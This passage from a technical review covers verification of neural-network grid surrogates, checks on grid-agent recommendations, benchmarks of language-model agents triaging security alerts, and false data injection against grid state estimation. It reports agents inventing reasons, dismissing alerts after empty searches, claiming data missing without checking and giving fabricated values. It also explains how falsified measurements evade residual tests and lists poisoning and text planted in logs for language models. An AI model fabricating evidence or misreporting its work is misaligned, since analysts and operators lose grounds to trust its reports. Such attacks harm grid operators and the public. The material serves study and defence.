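If engineers test the surrogate only at loadings up to 90 per cent, they will find no error. Even if 10 of 1,000 test points were at the limit and the rest at or below 90 per cent, the average error would be only 0.4 percentage points. Beyond 90 per cent, the reported loading falls as the true loading rises. Line B in the first example has a continuous limit of 700 MW and carries 740 MW after the loss of line A, but the surrogate would report 300 MW.

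The function is simple, but it is built from ReLUs, the units that calculate max(0, something) in many neural networks. A unit that stays at zero throughout the test data can have any weight without affecting the score.

### How verification finds the worst case

More test points would probably expose this surrogate, but a real one may have hundreds of inputs, and no sample covers every combination. Formal verification instead treats the error as a quantity to maximise over a whole range of inputs. The difficulty is that max(0, x − 0.9) has a kink, which standard linear optimisation cannot handle. Engineers therefore replace it with a variable z and a switch r that is either 0 or 1. For x between 0 and 1, the constraints are:

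- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ x − 0.9
- z ≤ 0.1r
- z ≤ (x − 0.9) + 0.9(1 − r)

If r = 0, the constraints force z to be 0 and x to be at most 0.9. If r = 1, they force z to equal x − 0.9. The four constraints therefore describe the unit exactly. The surrogate's underestimate is 4z. Its maximum is 0 when r = 0 and 0.4 when r = 1, at x = 1. The solver thus proves that x = 1 is the worst input in the range.

A network with 150 such units has 150 switches and up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of settings. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

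A newer method replaces the exact description with straight-line bounds, which are much quicker to calculate. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a widely used program of this type, which calculates a bound over the whole input range and, if that bound is inconclusive, splits the range and calculates a bound for each part.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the toy surrogate could ever set off an alarm at 95 per cent. Since z is at least 0, the reported loading is at most x, and therefore at most 100 per cent. This bound is too loose to rule out an alarm. Splitting the range at x = 0.9 gives a maximum of 90 per cent in each part, which proves that the alarm would never sound.

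### What researchers have verified

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis introduced verification to power systems, using neural networks that classify operating points as safe or unsafe. They examined how far an operating point could move before its classification changed. On a 162-bus grid, the solver started from zero generation and searched for the nearest point that the neural network classified as safe. It found one at a distance of 65.2 per cent of the input range, although the nearest truly safe point was at 66.2 per cent. The search took 22 seconds for a neural network in which 80 per cent of the weights were zero, but had produced no answer after 50 minutes for one without this restriction.

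In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest violations of generator and line limits that neural networks' outputs could cause on grids of up to 300 buses, using the DC approximation. Each load could vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. On a 118-bus grid with a maximum demand of 4,242 MW, the neural networks' mean error was only 0.31 per cent of the generators' limits.

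| Violation on the 118-bus grid | Generator limits | Line limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average over test cases | 8 MW | 1 MW |
| Largest in all 100,000 training and test cases | 149 MW | 16 MW |
| Largest possible in the input range | 998 MW | 511 MW |

The largest possible line violation was over 30 times the largest in the data. The worst inputs lay at the edges of the training range, as in the toy case. On three of the grids, narrowing the range by 8 percentage points at each end cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value. Engineers can therefore reduce the danger by training a network on a wider range of conditions than they will allow in service. On a 57-bus grid, verification proved that no input in the range would cause a line overload.

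Later studies included more difficult physics. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reformulated problems containing network equations so that general-purpose verification programs could handle them. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) verified the cost of a surrogate's plans, still under the DC approximation.

Giraud and colleagues moved to the full AC equations and added the verifier's bounds to the training, so that training reduced a neural network's worst case as well as its average error. For the network that predicts voltages on the 793-bus system, this cut the bound on the worst voltage violation from 53 to 0.35 per unit. The first figure, 53 times the nominal voltage, mainly reflects how loose the bound was for the ordinarily trained network. The improved network's largest violation in the test cases was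 0.05 per unit, so its true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use, since voltages normally have to stay within roughly 0.05 to 0.1 per unit of nominal.

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) includes the operator's response in the search. Its neural networks choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, and the control room then adjusts generation to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The search looks for the conditions that leave the most demand unserved after the best adjustment. With the largest network on a 118-bus grid, it found a case 42 per cent worse than the worst of 100 random samples. The method gives only a lower bound, so the true worst case may be worse still, and the search can prove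 that a tool is dangerous but not that it is safe.

| Study | What it bounds | Largest grid | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | Distance to a change of classification | 162 buses | 22 seconds, or no answer after 50 minutes |
| Venzke and colleagues | Limit violations (DC) | 300 buses | About 5 minutes on average |
| *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* | Excess cost (DC) | 1,354 buses | Limit of 6 hours |
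| Giraud and colleagues | Limit violations (AC) | 793 buses | Limit of 5 minutes |
| Chevalier and colleagues | Unserved demand after switching (AC) | 118 buses | About 31 seconds |

These times are acceptable for a check before a model enters service. But a proof covers one set of weights, one range of inputs and usually one network layout, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining, and often after a line goes out for maintenance. Large national grids have many thousands of buses, far more than the grids in the table.

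### Checking each recommendation

Control room operators can run each recommendation through a conventional power-flow program instead of proving anything about the model. Dai and colleagues note that the model then only makes proposals, and separate rules must govern what happens to them.

The check is often fast enough to finish before an operator must act. In *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026), a new solver averaged 1.1 milliseconds per outage on a 1,354-bus grid and 6.8 milliseconds on a 9,241-bus grid. Pandapower, an established open-source program, took 20 and 97 milliseconds. At those speeds, checking one recommendation against 1,750 outages on the smaller grid would take about 2 seconds with the new solver and 36 seconds with pandapower. For 10,000 outages on the larger grid, it would take just over a minute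 with the new solver and about 16 minutes with pandapower. An operator with fifteen minutes to relieve line B has time for all but the last, and even that becomes feasible if several processors share the outages. Surrogates are more useful for searching through thousands of possible actions. A slower power-flow program can then check the best few.

Software can also correct a recommendation that fails the check. If a₀ is the recommended action, a safety filter finds the permitted action a that is closest to it:

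minimise ‖a − a₀‖² subject to every limit, now and after any single outage

In the example of line B, a filter would raise the shift of generation from 100 to 225 MW, the smallest shift that also protects against the loss of line C. The operator needs to see this change, because the corrected action is more than twice as large as the original and may cost more than a different remedy. If the power stations could move only 180 MW, no shift between them would be enough, and the filter would have to report that it found no permitted action. The control room should log corrections, because frequent large ones are a sign that the model is getting worse.

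*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks with a built-in repair step that turns their output into a plan that satisfies the constraints. GridSFM's predictions can also serve as the starting point for a conventional solver. A poor prediction may slow the solver or stop it finding an answer, but the solver still applies the grid's equations to the final plan. Cutting a prediction back to its limit works only for quantities that operators control directly, such as a generator's output. Giraud and colleagues point out that voltages and line flows depend on the state of the whole grid, so they need stronger guarantees.

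Checking recommendations does not catch dangers missing from the model's output. If the toy surrogate puts a line at 60 per cent of its limit when it is actually at the limit, the tool recommends nothing, so there is nothing to check. Control rooms face a similar risk when they use a quick estimate to decide which outages to simulate in full. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tested a standard linear estimate on a stressed 1,354-bus grid. In one group of outages that all caused overloads, the estimate predicted no overload for 97 per cent of them.

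Manoharan addresses errors in the quick linear estimate by simulating a random sample of outages in full each time the grid's condition changes. The program uses the sample to gauge how often the estimate is wrong under current conditions and to decide which of the other outages it can skip. In the hardest test, 33.5 per cent of the outages skipped on the linear estimate alone would have caused overloads. Adding a 10 per cent safety margin did not help. With the random sample, the share fell to 1.1 per cent, and the program simulated 47 per cent of outages in full.

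That still leaves about ten dangerous outages among the roughly 930 it skipped. The method's formal guarantee is weaker, giving 90 per cent confidence that overloads would occur in up to 15 per cent of the outages the program judges skippable. The N-1 rule allows no overloads, so Manoharan presents the method as a screen that does not replace full checks where policy requires them. On a 300-bus grid, the method cut the calculation from about three seconds to 0.8, a saving too small to justify the weaker guarantee for a single recommendation.

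### What the check assumes

A dangerous action can pass a simulator's checks if the simulator's model of the grid is wrong. For instance, if the model still includes a line that is out for maintenance, the simulation may send power along a path that is unavailable. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong connections, mixed units and missing constraints among the errors that can invalidate a study. A limit of 7 per unit means 700 megavolt-amperes (MVA) on a 100 MVA base but 7,000 MVA on a 1,000 MVA base, and a line given the higher limit by mistake would pass almost any overload check.

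Agreement between the surrogate and the simulator does not rule out such errors, because a surrogate trained on the simulator's results contains the same wrong limit. Comparing the simulator's predictions with later measurements is a more independent test.

The measurements also have to be accurate. The 225 MW shift brings line B down to exactly 650 MW, which leaves no margin if C then fails. If the true flow on B could be 13 MW higher than the estimate, the operator has to move about 258 MW. The extra shift covers ordinary measurement error, but an attacker who falsifies measurements can cause much larger errors.

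Finally, the simulation has to cover the limit being checked. A DC calculation cannot detect low voltage because it assumes voltages are fixed. Manoharan's guarantee uses the AC equations but covers only overloaded lines. It also excludes outages for which the power-flow program found no solution, about 5 per cent of outages on the 300-bus grid. Manoharan attributes these to outages that cut off part of the grid, and the result still held when they were counted as violations. An operator checking a recommendation should likewise treat a missing solution as a failed check, because it may mean that the grid has no workable state after the outage.

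### Why a power-flow check does not establish stability

Power flow describes the grid after it has settled, and Meng and colleagues stress that it cannot show whether the grid will settle after a disturbance. The difference is clear for a single generator connected to a large grid. Its rotor turns in step with the grid but slightly ahead of it, by an angle δ. The angle changes according to

(2H / ω) · d²δ/dt² = Pₘ − Pₑ

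where Pₘ is the mechanical power driving the rotor, Pₑ is the electrical power it delivers, H measures its inertia and ω is the grid's normal frequency in radians per second. The delivered power is Pₘₐₓ sin δ, where Pₘₐₓ is the most the connection can carry.

Suppose Pₘ is 1 per unit, Pₘₐₓ is 2, H is 4 seconds and the grid runs at 50 hertz. The rotor settles at 30 degrees. A short circuit then stops all power delivery until breakers disconnect the damaged line. Losing the line lowers Pₘₐₓ to 1.5. A power-flow check gives an acceptable new state, with the rotor at about 42 degrees.

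Whether the generator reaches that state depends on how fast the breakers open. During the short circuit the rotor speeds up, because nothing opposes the mechanical power. After the breakers open, the remaining connection can slow it down, but only until the angle reaches 138 degrees, beyond which the rotor speeds up again. The rotor can recover only if the energy it gained is no more than the connection can absorb before then. The latest safe angle for the breakers to open, δ_c, satisfies

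1 × (138° − 30°) = 1.5 × (cos δ_c − cos 138°), with the left side in radians

This gives an angle of about 59 degrees, which the rotor reaches after 0.16 seconds. The generator recovers if the breakers open after 0.10 seconds but falls out of step if they take 0.20 seconds, although the power-flow result is the same in both cases.

A real grid needs a dynamic simulation, which follows many generators, their controllers and the protective relays through the disturbance in small time steps. This takes longer than a power flow calculation and needs more data. Surrogates can also learn from such calculations. The labels for Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's 14-bus network included whether small oscillations would die away, but that test does not show whether a generator would survive a short circuit.

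### What cyber defence has instead

The nearest equivalent in cyber defence is to calculate from the network's configuration which connections a new firewall rule would block. But the calculation does not show which of those connections people need, or whether an intruder is using any of them. Security teams therefore rely on measures that limit the damage of a wrong decision.

One such measure is to prefer reversible actions. If the engineer can lift a mistaken lock with a phone call, the mistake might cost $500 instead of the $5,000 assumed earlier. Locking would then be worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.5 per cent, rather than 4.8 per cent. Alerts with a precision of 1.9 per cent would justify automatic locking, although about 98 per cent of the locks would still affect innocent users. Reversibility has limits, because unlocking the account does not recover the time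 lost during a storm, and reconnecting a laptop does not retrieve files that an intruder has already copied.

An allow-list specifies in advance which actions the software may take and on which machines. It might let the software isolate office laptops but never the servers that control substations. The software can enforce this rule exactly, just as it can enforce a line limit. But the rule covers only the type of action and the type of machine, so the software may still isolate the wrong laptop. The rule also stops the software from isolating a protected server when an intruder is on it.

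In a trial isolation, the team disconnects one machine or blocks one kind of traffic and watches for problems. This can reveal an undocumented dependency, but a short trial easily misses one that is rarely used. If a legitimate program uses a connection briefly once a day, at an unpredictable time, a ten-minute trial has only a 0.7 per cent chance of interrupting it. Because the trial runs on the real network, it may also alert the intruder, who can go quiet or switch to another machine. A simulated power outage does not affect the real grid, and power flows, unlike an intruder, do not adapt to evade the test.

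A power company can use physical checks for some security decisions. Before analysts cut a substation's network connection, grid operators can simulate the contingencies they would have to handle without remote control of its breakers. If every remedy still works, the company can cut the connection with less risk. The simulation shows only how the disconnection would affect the grid, so analysts still have to judge from the logs how likely it is that someone has broken in.

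## Whether a language model's advice rests on evidence

Conventional software can check an action that a language-model agent recommends for the grid, but not the agent's reasons for it. In a security operations centre (SOC), an analyst often has only the agent's reasons to judge by, because no calculation can show whether a login was malicious.

### Grounding and correctness

A statement is grounded if evidence that the tool actually retrieved or calculated supports it. It is correct if it is true.

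Suppose the 02:40 login came from an intruder who had taken over the engineer's account. An agent escalates the alert to an analyst and says that the account failed the phone check four times. The agent never searched the phone-check records, which contain no failures. Its verdict is right, but it made up the reason. The analyst may lose half an hour investigating the phone system, and has no grounds for expecting the next verdict to be right.

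Suppose the agent finds a passed phone check and no failed passwords, and closes the alert. Both findings are correct, but the intruder stole the session after the phone check, and the evidence of copied files is in a server log that the agent did not search. The verdict is wrong even though evidence supports every statement in the explanation.

An analyst can check grounding immediately by comparing each of the agent's statements with its search results, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a closed alert was an attack. The analyst needs a record of the searches, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any verdict. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish such after-the-fact narratives from explanations that people can test. Even a grounded explanation can mislead if an attacker has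 falsified the logs the agent searched.

Dismissing an alert takes more evidence than escalating it. One suspicious record can justify escalation, but dismissal implies there was no attack, so the search has to be wide enough that it would probably have found an attack if there had been one.

### Five methods on the same alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, researchers from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University describe ALERT-BENCH, a test they built to measure how well agents gather evidence. They replayed four days of recorded logs, including a staged attack, through a program that SOCs use to collect and search logs. Each test started with a single alert. The agent could look up related alerts, search for events involving an address or user, count alerts over time and look for unusual patterns. It then had to dismiss or escalate the alert.

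Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They published some of the counts below, and the rest can be calculated from their rates and totals.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
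| Self-Refine | Decides, then reviews its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Takes the majority verdict of three ReAct runs | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Decides, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

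The logs usually contained enough evidence, since at least one method escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts. A SOC that ran all five methods and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would miss only 11.6 per cent of the attack alerts. It would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts and have to run five investigations for every alert.

### Why the agents missed attacks

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. A search can find nothing because the network was quiet, or because the agent chose the wrong machine or too short a period.

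Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 937 of those dismissals (81.6 per cent) were right. Dismissing alerts at random would have been right about as often, because 82.0 per cent of all the alerts were harmless. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, nearly all such dismissals would be right, so it would be hard to notice that agents were dismissing alerts without evidence.

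Empty searches may not have caused the wrong dismissals, because some attacks may be both harder to search for and harder to recognise. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, escalating 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found no records.

Self-review made decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. In 74 of those cases it found no new record and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Most of its changes turned dismissals into escalations, and the number of harmless alerts escalated rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong, mostly by dismissing alerts it had first escalated. The number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

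The agents also did no more work before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may never be checked again. The number of searches differed by at most 25 per cent between the two decisions, and four of the five methods found fewer records before dismissals. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

### AIDA

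The researchers designed a sixth method, AIDA, to avoid these faults. It divides the work among four components, which share a permanent record of the evidence:

1. The Strategist chooses up to five searches, then proposes a verdict and cites the records that support it.
2. The Executor, which is conventional software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
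3. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
4. The Judge gives the final verdict or orders another round of searches, up to a maximum of three rounds.

AIDA needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or after a sufficiently complete search. An empty search alone leaves the question open.

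In one case, a user's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed that this was an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins seemed too close together for a person. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. The Strategist's facts were accurate but did not support its conclusion.

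AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 per cent, and escalated 12 harmless ones. Three of the missed alerts had log lines identical to those of harmless alerts apart from the time and a process number. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents. Agents using this method averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The debate between components contributed less than the design suggests. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all of which would have escalated harmless alerts. The Adversary and the Judge therefore removed false alerts but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full design, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The reduction in missed attacks must have come from how the Strategist gathers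 and weighs evidence. A SOC could probably get most of the benefit by changing how its agent searches, without adding the other components.

### What AIDA's result depends on

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may miss fewer attacks with any of the six methods. AIDA's F1 score varied widely across five openly available models, from 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.95 with Qwen3.5 9B. Qwen3.5 9B is far smaller than some of the models it beat. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have helped it.

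The attacks in the main test were nearly all alike. In 220 of the 225 attack alerts, someone was probing a web server for hidden pages or for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. The other five alerts came from a scan for network services and an attempt to gain administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them.

Those 220 alerts also came from two detection rules, both for requests that the web server had rejected, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts with no false ones, which is better than AIDA. Nobody could have known that in advance, and in most companies broken links would also trigger the same rules. But because the two rules separated attacks from harmless activity so well in this sample, the test provides little evidence about alerts from rules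 that respond to both, which are the alerts that take up analysts' time.

Results on a second recording are somewhat reassuring. It includes password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and 20 of its 337 sampled alerts belonged to attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and escalated two harmless alerts. It missed one attack alert because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, found only the original alert, and did not search further. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the Strategist's verdict.

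The base rate matters even more. Attacks made up 18 per cent of the alerts in the main test, and AIDA's precision was 94.8 per cent. If only one alert in 1,000 belonged to an attack, and AIDA's detection rate (218 of 225) and false-positive rate (12 of 1,022) stayed the same, its precision would fall to 7.6 per cent. Out of 100,000 alerts, it would escalate 97 of the 100 attack alerts and about 1,173 harmless ones.

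That could still be worthwhile, since analysts would read 1,270 alerts instead of 100,000, and the investigations would cost about $10,900. But about 12 of every 13 escalated cases would be harmless, even though each would come with a written argument for an attack. Direct-Prompt's precision would be about 38 per cent at the same base rate, but it would miss 40 of the 100 attack alerts. The 38 per cent is also very uncertain, because Direct-Prompt's false-positive rate is based on a single harmless alert that it wrongly flagged.

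### Other security benchmarks

Other tests leave out part of the triage task. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) used attacks on a test company's cloud systems, with 57 tables of logs. They linked related pieces of evidence in a graph and built 7,542 questions from it. Each question gives the agent one piece of evidence and asks for another, so the agent has to trace the connection through the logs.

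Microsoft (2025) reported in October that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best average score, 56.2 per cent. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the score is a poor guide to what current ones can do. The questions are also easier than triage in one respect. There may be nothing to find when investigating a real alert, but every question has an answer somewhere in the logs, so an agent that has found nothing should keep looking.

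*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests how well models interpret evidence they are given, but not whether they can find it themselves. Its multiple-choice questions cover published reports on attackers and reports of what malicious programs did when researchers ran them in isolation. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains the two ways of scoring the answers. Under exact matching, a model must select all the correct options and no others. The other score divides the number of correct options selected by the number of options that are correct, selected or both. If A and C are correct and a model selects A, C and D, it scores 0 on the first and 2/3 on the second.

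### Leaving calculation to the solver

A language model can produce a plausible line loading without calculating anything. Developers of grid agents prevent this by having the model call a solver, a conventional program that does the electrical calculation. The model turns the operator's question into a structured request, software checks the request's format, the solver runs, and the model explains the stored result.

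*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design of this kind from the US laboratory NREL. The model suggests actions, which are tested in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the actual grid. Software removes actions that would cause serious problems, and the operator chooses among the rest.

The only test in the report is of matching equipment names. The real-time and planning models of a grid often use different names for the same equipment, and staff usually need weeks to match them. A small language model did so within a minute. Simulations of one event on the converted planning model and on the real-time model gave very similar results. This supports the name matching but does not measure the quality of eGridGPT's advice to operators.

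In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested their agent on standard grids of up to 300 buses. The agent solved the optimal power flow problem on a 118-bus grid every time with each language model they tried. This mainly tests whether the model can call the right program, since the solver computes the solution.

The most thorough test, reported in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), used a 35-bus simulation of the Greek transmission network. Its system does not let the language model write numbers. The model writes a reference to a stored result, and separate software inserts the value with its unit, name and time. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the text and shows a standard summary of the result.

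Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each. In all 331 runs that ended in an answer, the results supported every number. When they removed the software layer, and with it several safeguards, and gave the same model the raw results, only 107 of 273 answers had numbers that the results supported. When they removed only the two safeguards that summarise results and check answers, unsupported numbers reached the user in 9 of 132 runs.

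RTE, the French grid operator, is at an earlier stage. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, connected agents to the company's own simulator. In preliminary tests on standard grids and real-size French ones, an agent completed a contingency analysis. Picault and Goubet have not yet published error rates. The software can export a study as an ordinary program, so that an engineer can rerun it without the language model.

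### What a solver does not check

A solver guarantees correct arithmetic for the problem it receives. The language model still chooses which study to run, supplies the inputs and interprets the results, and it can make mistakes in all three.

In the earlier example, an operator might ask whether the grid could cope with the loss of line A. An agent that ran only one power flow would correctly report that line B would stay below its fifteen-minute limit. But its answer would omit the main danger, a further failure of line C, because it had not run the second study.

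In the Greek test, the agent chose the wrong source, date, hour or number of items in 11 of the 310 runs that required it to retrieve data or run a simulation. For example, it answered a question about wind output with a figure for solar output, and a question about demand with a forecast of generation. Every number was real, so the grounding check passed all 11 answers. At that rate, an operator who asked 50 questions in a shift would get one or two such answers. The labels beside each value make these errors visible, but Mylonas and colleagues have not yet tested whether operators notice them.

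Two of GridMind's results are hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues asked it for the five most critical lines on the 118-bus grid, using six language models in turn. It gave the same list and a worst overload of 137 per cent with five of them, but with GPT-5 Mini it replaced one line and reported 165 per cent.

The researchers had no reference answer for this task, and suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stresses that the other models missed. If it did, the five models that agreed overlooked the worst case; otherwise, GPT-5 Mini probably ran a different calculation. Either way, a solver produced the numbers, and an operator who saw only one answer would have no reason to doubt it. Exhaustive contingency analysis with a fixed ranking rule would have shown which answer was right, so there is little reason to leave the ranking to a language model.

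In another published example, GridMind reported that it had solved the 118-bus grid and rated the solution as good, but the same answer gave total demand as 4,242 MW and total generation as 3,868 MW. A valid solution cannot leave 374 MW of demand without a source. The agent pointed out the discrepancy and suggested that it might come from how the program reports its totals. The answer still reached the user, although GridMind's design includes a check that should reject a mismatch of more than 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on the usual base.

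In Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* article, Kim says that all numerical results and recommendations come from tested tools and that the system verifies them before users see them. The paper's claim is narrower and fits the evidence better. It says only that the reported numbers come from the tools, and it accepts that agents may invent things in their reasoning.

A contingency analysis of a national grid can produce more output than a language model can process at once, so RTE's software first filters and combines the results. The agent can request the details, but only if something in the summary prompts it to. Picault and Goubet list grounding as one of their unsolved problems, and want every summary to be traceable to the underlying data.

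### What models know about power systems

Choosing the right study and interpreting its results takes knowledge of power systems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tested that knowledge with more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics, written by 94 experts. The scores below come from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) and are weighted towards harder questions.

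| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, with web search | Open-ended, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Guessing explains only part of the difference between the formats. If each question had four options, and GPT-5 could produce 67 per cent of the answers unaided and chose at random on the rest, it would score about 75 per cent, not 88. The options apparently also help a model pick out an answer it could not have produced without them. Operators' questions come without options, so the open-ended scores are more relevant. EPRI (2025) reports that the leading models scored between 46 and 71 per cent on expert-level open-ended questions, although *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) gives the best score as 63 per cent.

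All four models are at least a year old, and EPRI now updates its results as new models are released. The test also gives models no solver and no data from a real grid, so it measures what they know rather than how well they would work as part of an agent.

Web search made little difference to the average score, but it may have corrected some answers and spoiled others. If it corrected eight answers in 100 and made five correct ones wrong, the score would rise by only three points. EPRI Journal therefore advises utilities to check the quality of retrieved sources separately from the model's score. It also recommends starting with uses such as drafting and summarising, where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm.

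### Missing data that goes unmentioned

An explanation can mislead by omitting a failed search, even when evidence supports every line. For example, if the file server's log was unavailable when the agent investigated the engineer's login, the analyst needs to know that before closing the alert.

Having conventional software report the failure is safer than leaving that to the language model. AIDA's Executor, for example, records a failed search separately from an empty one. The Greek agent has a similar safeguard. When Mylonas and colleagues asked it for measurements that were missing from the database, the software reported the gap in 47 of 50 runs. In the other three, the model correctly replied that the data were unavailable, but it had no evidence for this because it had not checked. Without the software layer, the same model gave invented values in response to all 30 requests for missing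 data.

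## Data that an attacker has falsified

A tool can cite a real record for every statement and still be wrong if an attacker wrote the record. Attackers who only change their methods leave accurate records of what they did, but others falsify the data. The access they need depends on which data they target.

| What the attacker falsifies | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Several meters show too little power on a line | Control of those meters, or of the readings on their way to the control room, and knowledge of the grid's layout |
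| Inputs to a trained model | Slightly altered readings make a detector score an attack as normal | Influence over some inputs, and knowledge of the model or its past outputs |
| Training data | Wrong labels, or a hidden pattern that the model learns | Access to the stored data or its supplier, or a way to generate data the model will learn from |
| Text that a language model reads | A false explanation in a user name or web request | Often only the ability to send traffic that the target records |

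### False measurements that fit the grid's equations

Once state estimation has found the best-fitting condition, x̂, differences called residuals remain between the readings and the values the grid's equations imply for x̂. If J, the weighted sum of the squared residuals, is larger than ordinary measurement error would explain, the program reports bad data.

In a small example, lines A and B leave the same substation. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures their combined flow. Each of the three meters has a typical error of 10 MW. The lines actually carry 400 and 500 MW, and the equations require the third reading to equal the sum of the other two.

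| Readings | Line A | Line B | Combined | Estimate for B | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 400 | 500 | 900 | 500 | 0 |
| One false | 400 | 400 | 900 | 433 | 33 |
| Two false, in agreement | 400 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 0 |

Random errors would push J above 6.6 only 1 per cent of the time, so the test easily detects the single false reading. The two false readings that agree pass it perfectly. Contingency analysis then predicts that B would carry 400 + 0.6 × 400 = 640 MW after the loss of A, below its continuous limit of 700 MW, when the true figure is 740 MW. If A tripped and the false readings continued, B would overheat without an alarm, and the operator would not know there were only fifteen minutes to act.

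Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this weakness is general. Under the DC approximation, the readings are z = Hx plus measurement errors, where the matrix H describes the grid. If false data change the readings by Hc, which is exactly the effect that a real change c in the grid's condition would have, the estimate moves by c and the residuals become

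(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false part cancels out of the residuals, so no test based on them can detect it. In the paper's journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters. An attacker usually had to control only ten of the meters to give one chosen quantity a specific false value.

Such errors can cause physical damage if operators or software act on the estimate. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) found in simulation that false data could overload lines while shifting the apparent demand only moderately.

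An attack designed for the DC approximation will generally leave traces in the full AC equations. However, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, showed that an attacker who also knows the grid's current condition can leave the AC residuals unchanged. They then tried two checks that use more than one set of readings:

- A forecast test compares each estimate with a prediction from earlier ones. An attacker can evade it by introducing the error slowly.
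- A pattern test learns which combinations of voltages and angles occur in normal operation, and flags departures from them at any speed.

Both tests were run on a 118-bus grid and set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The pattern test detected every attack that shifted an angle by at least 0.05 degrees per time step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48 per cent of attacks and the forecast test detected 14 per cent. If that false-alarm rate applied to each check, a control room that checked every five minutes would get about 14 false alarms a day. The pattern test can also miss a false condition that resembles a normal one.

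Monitoring the control network does not reliably detect falsified values. Hoque and colleagues tested detectors on real control-system traffic, using the type and timing of messages but not the values inside them. The detectors caught 87 to 98 per cent of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11 to 35 per cent of those that changed the reported values.

### Inputs that mislead a trained model

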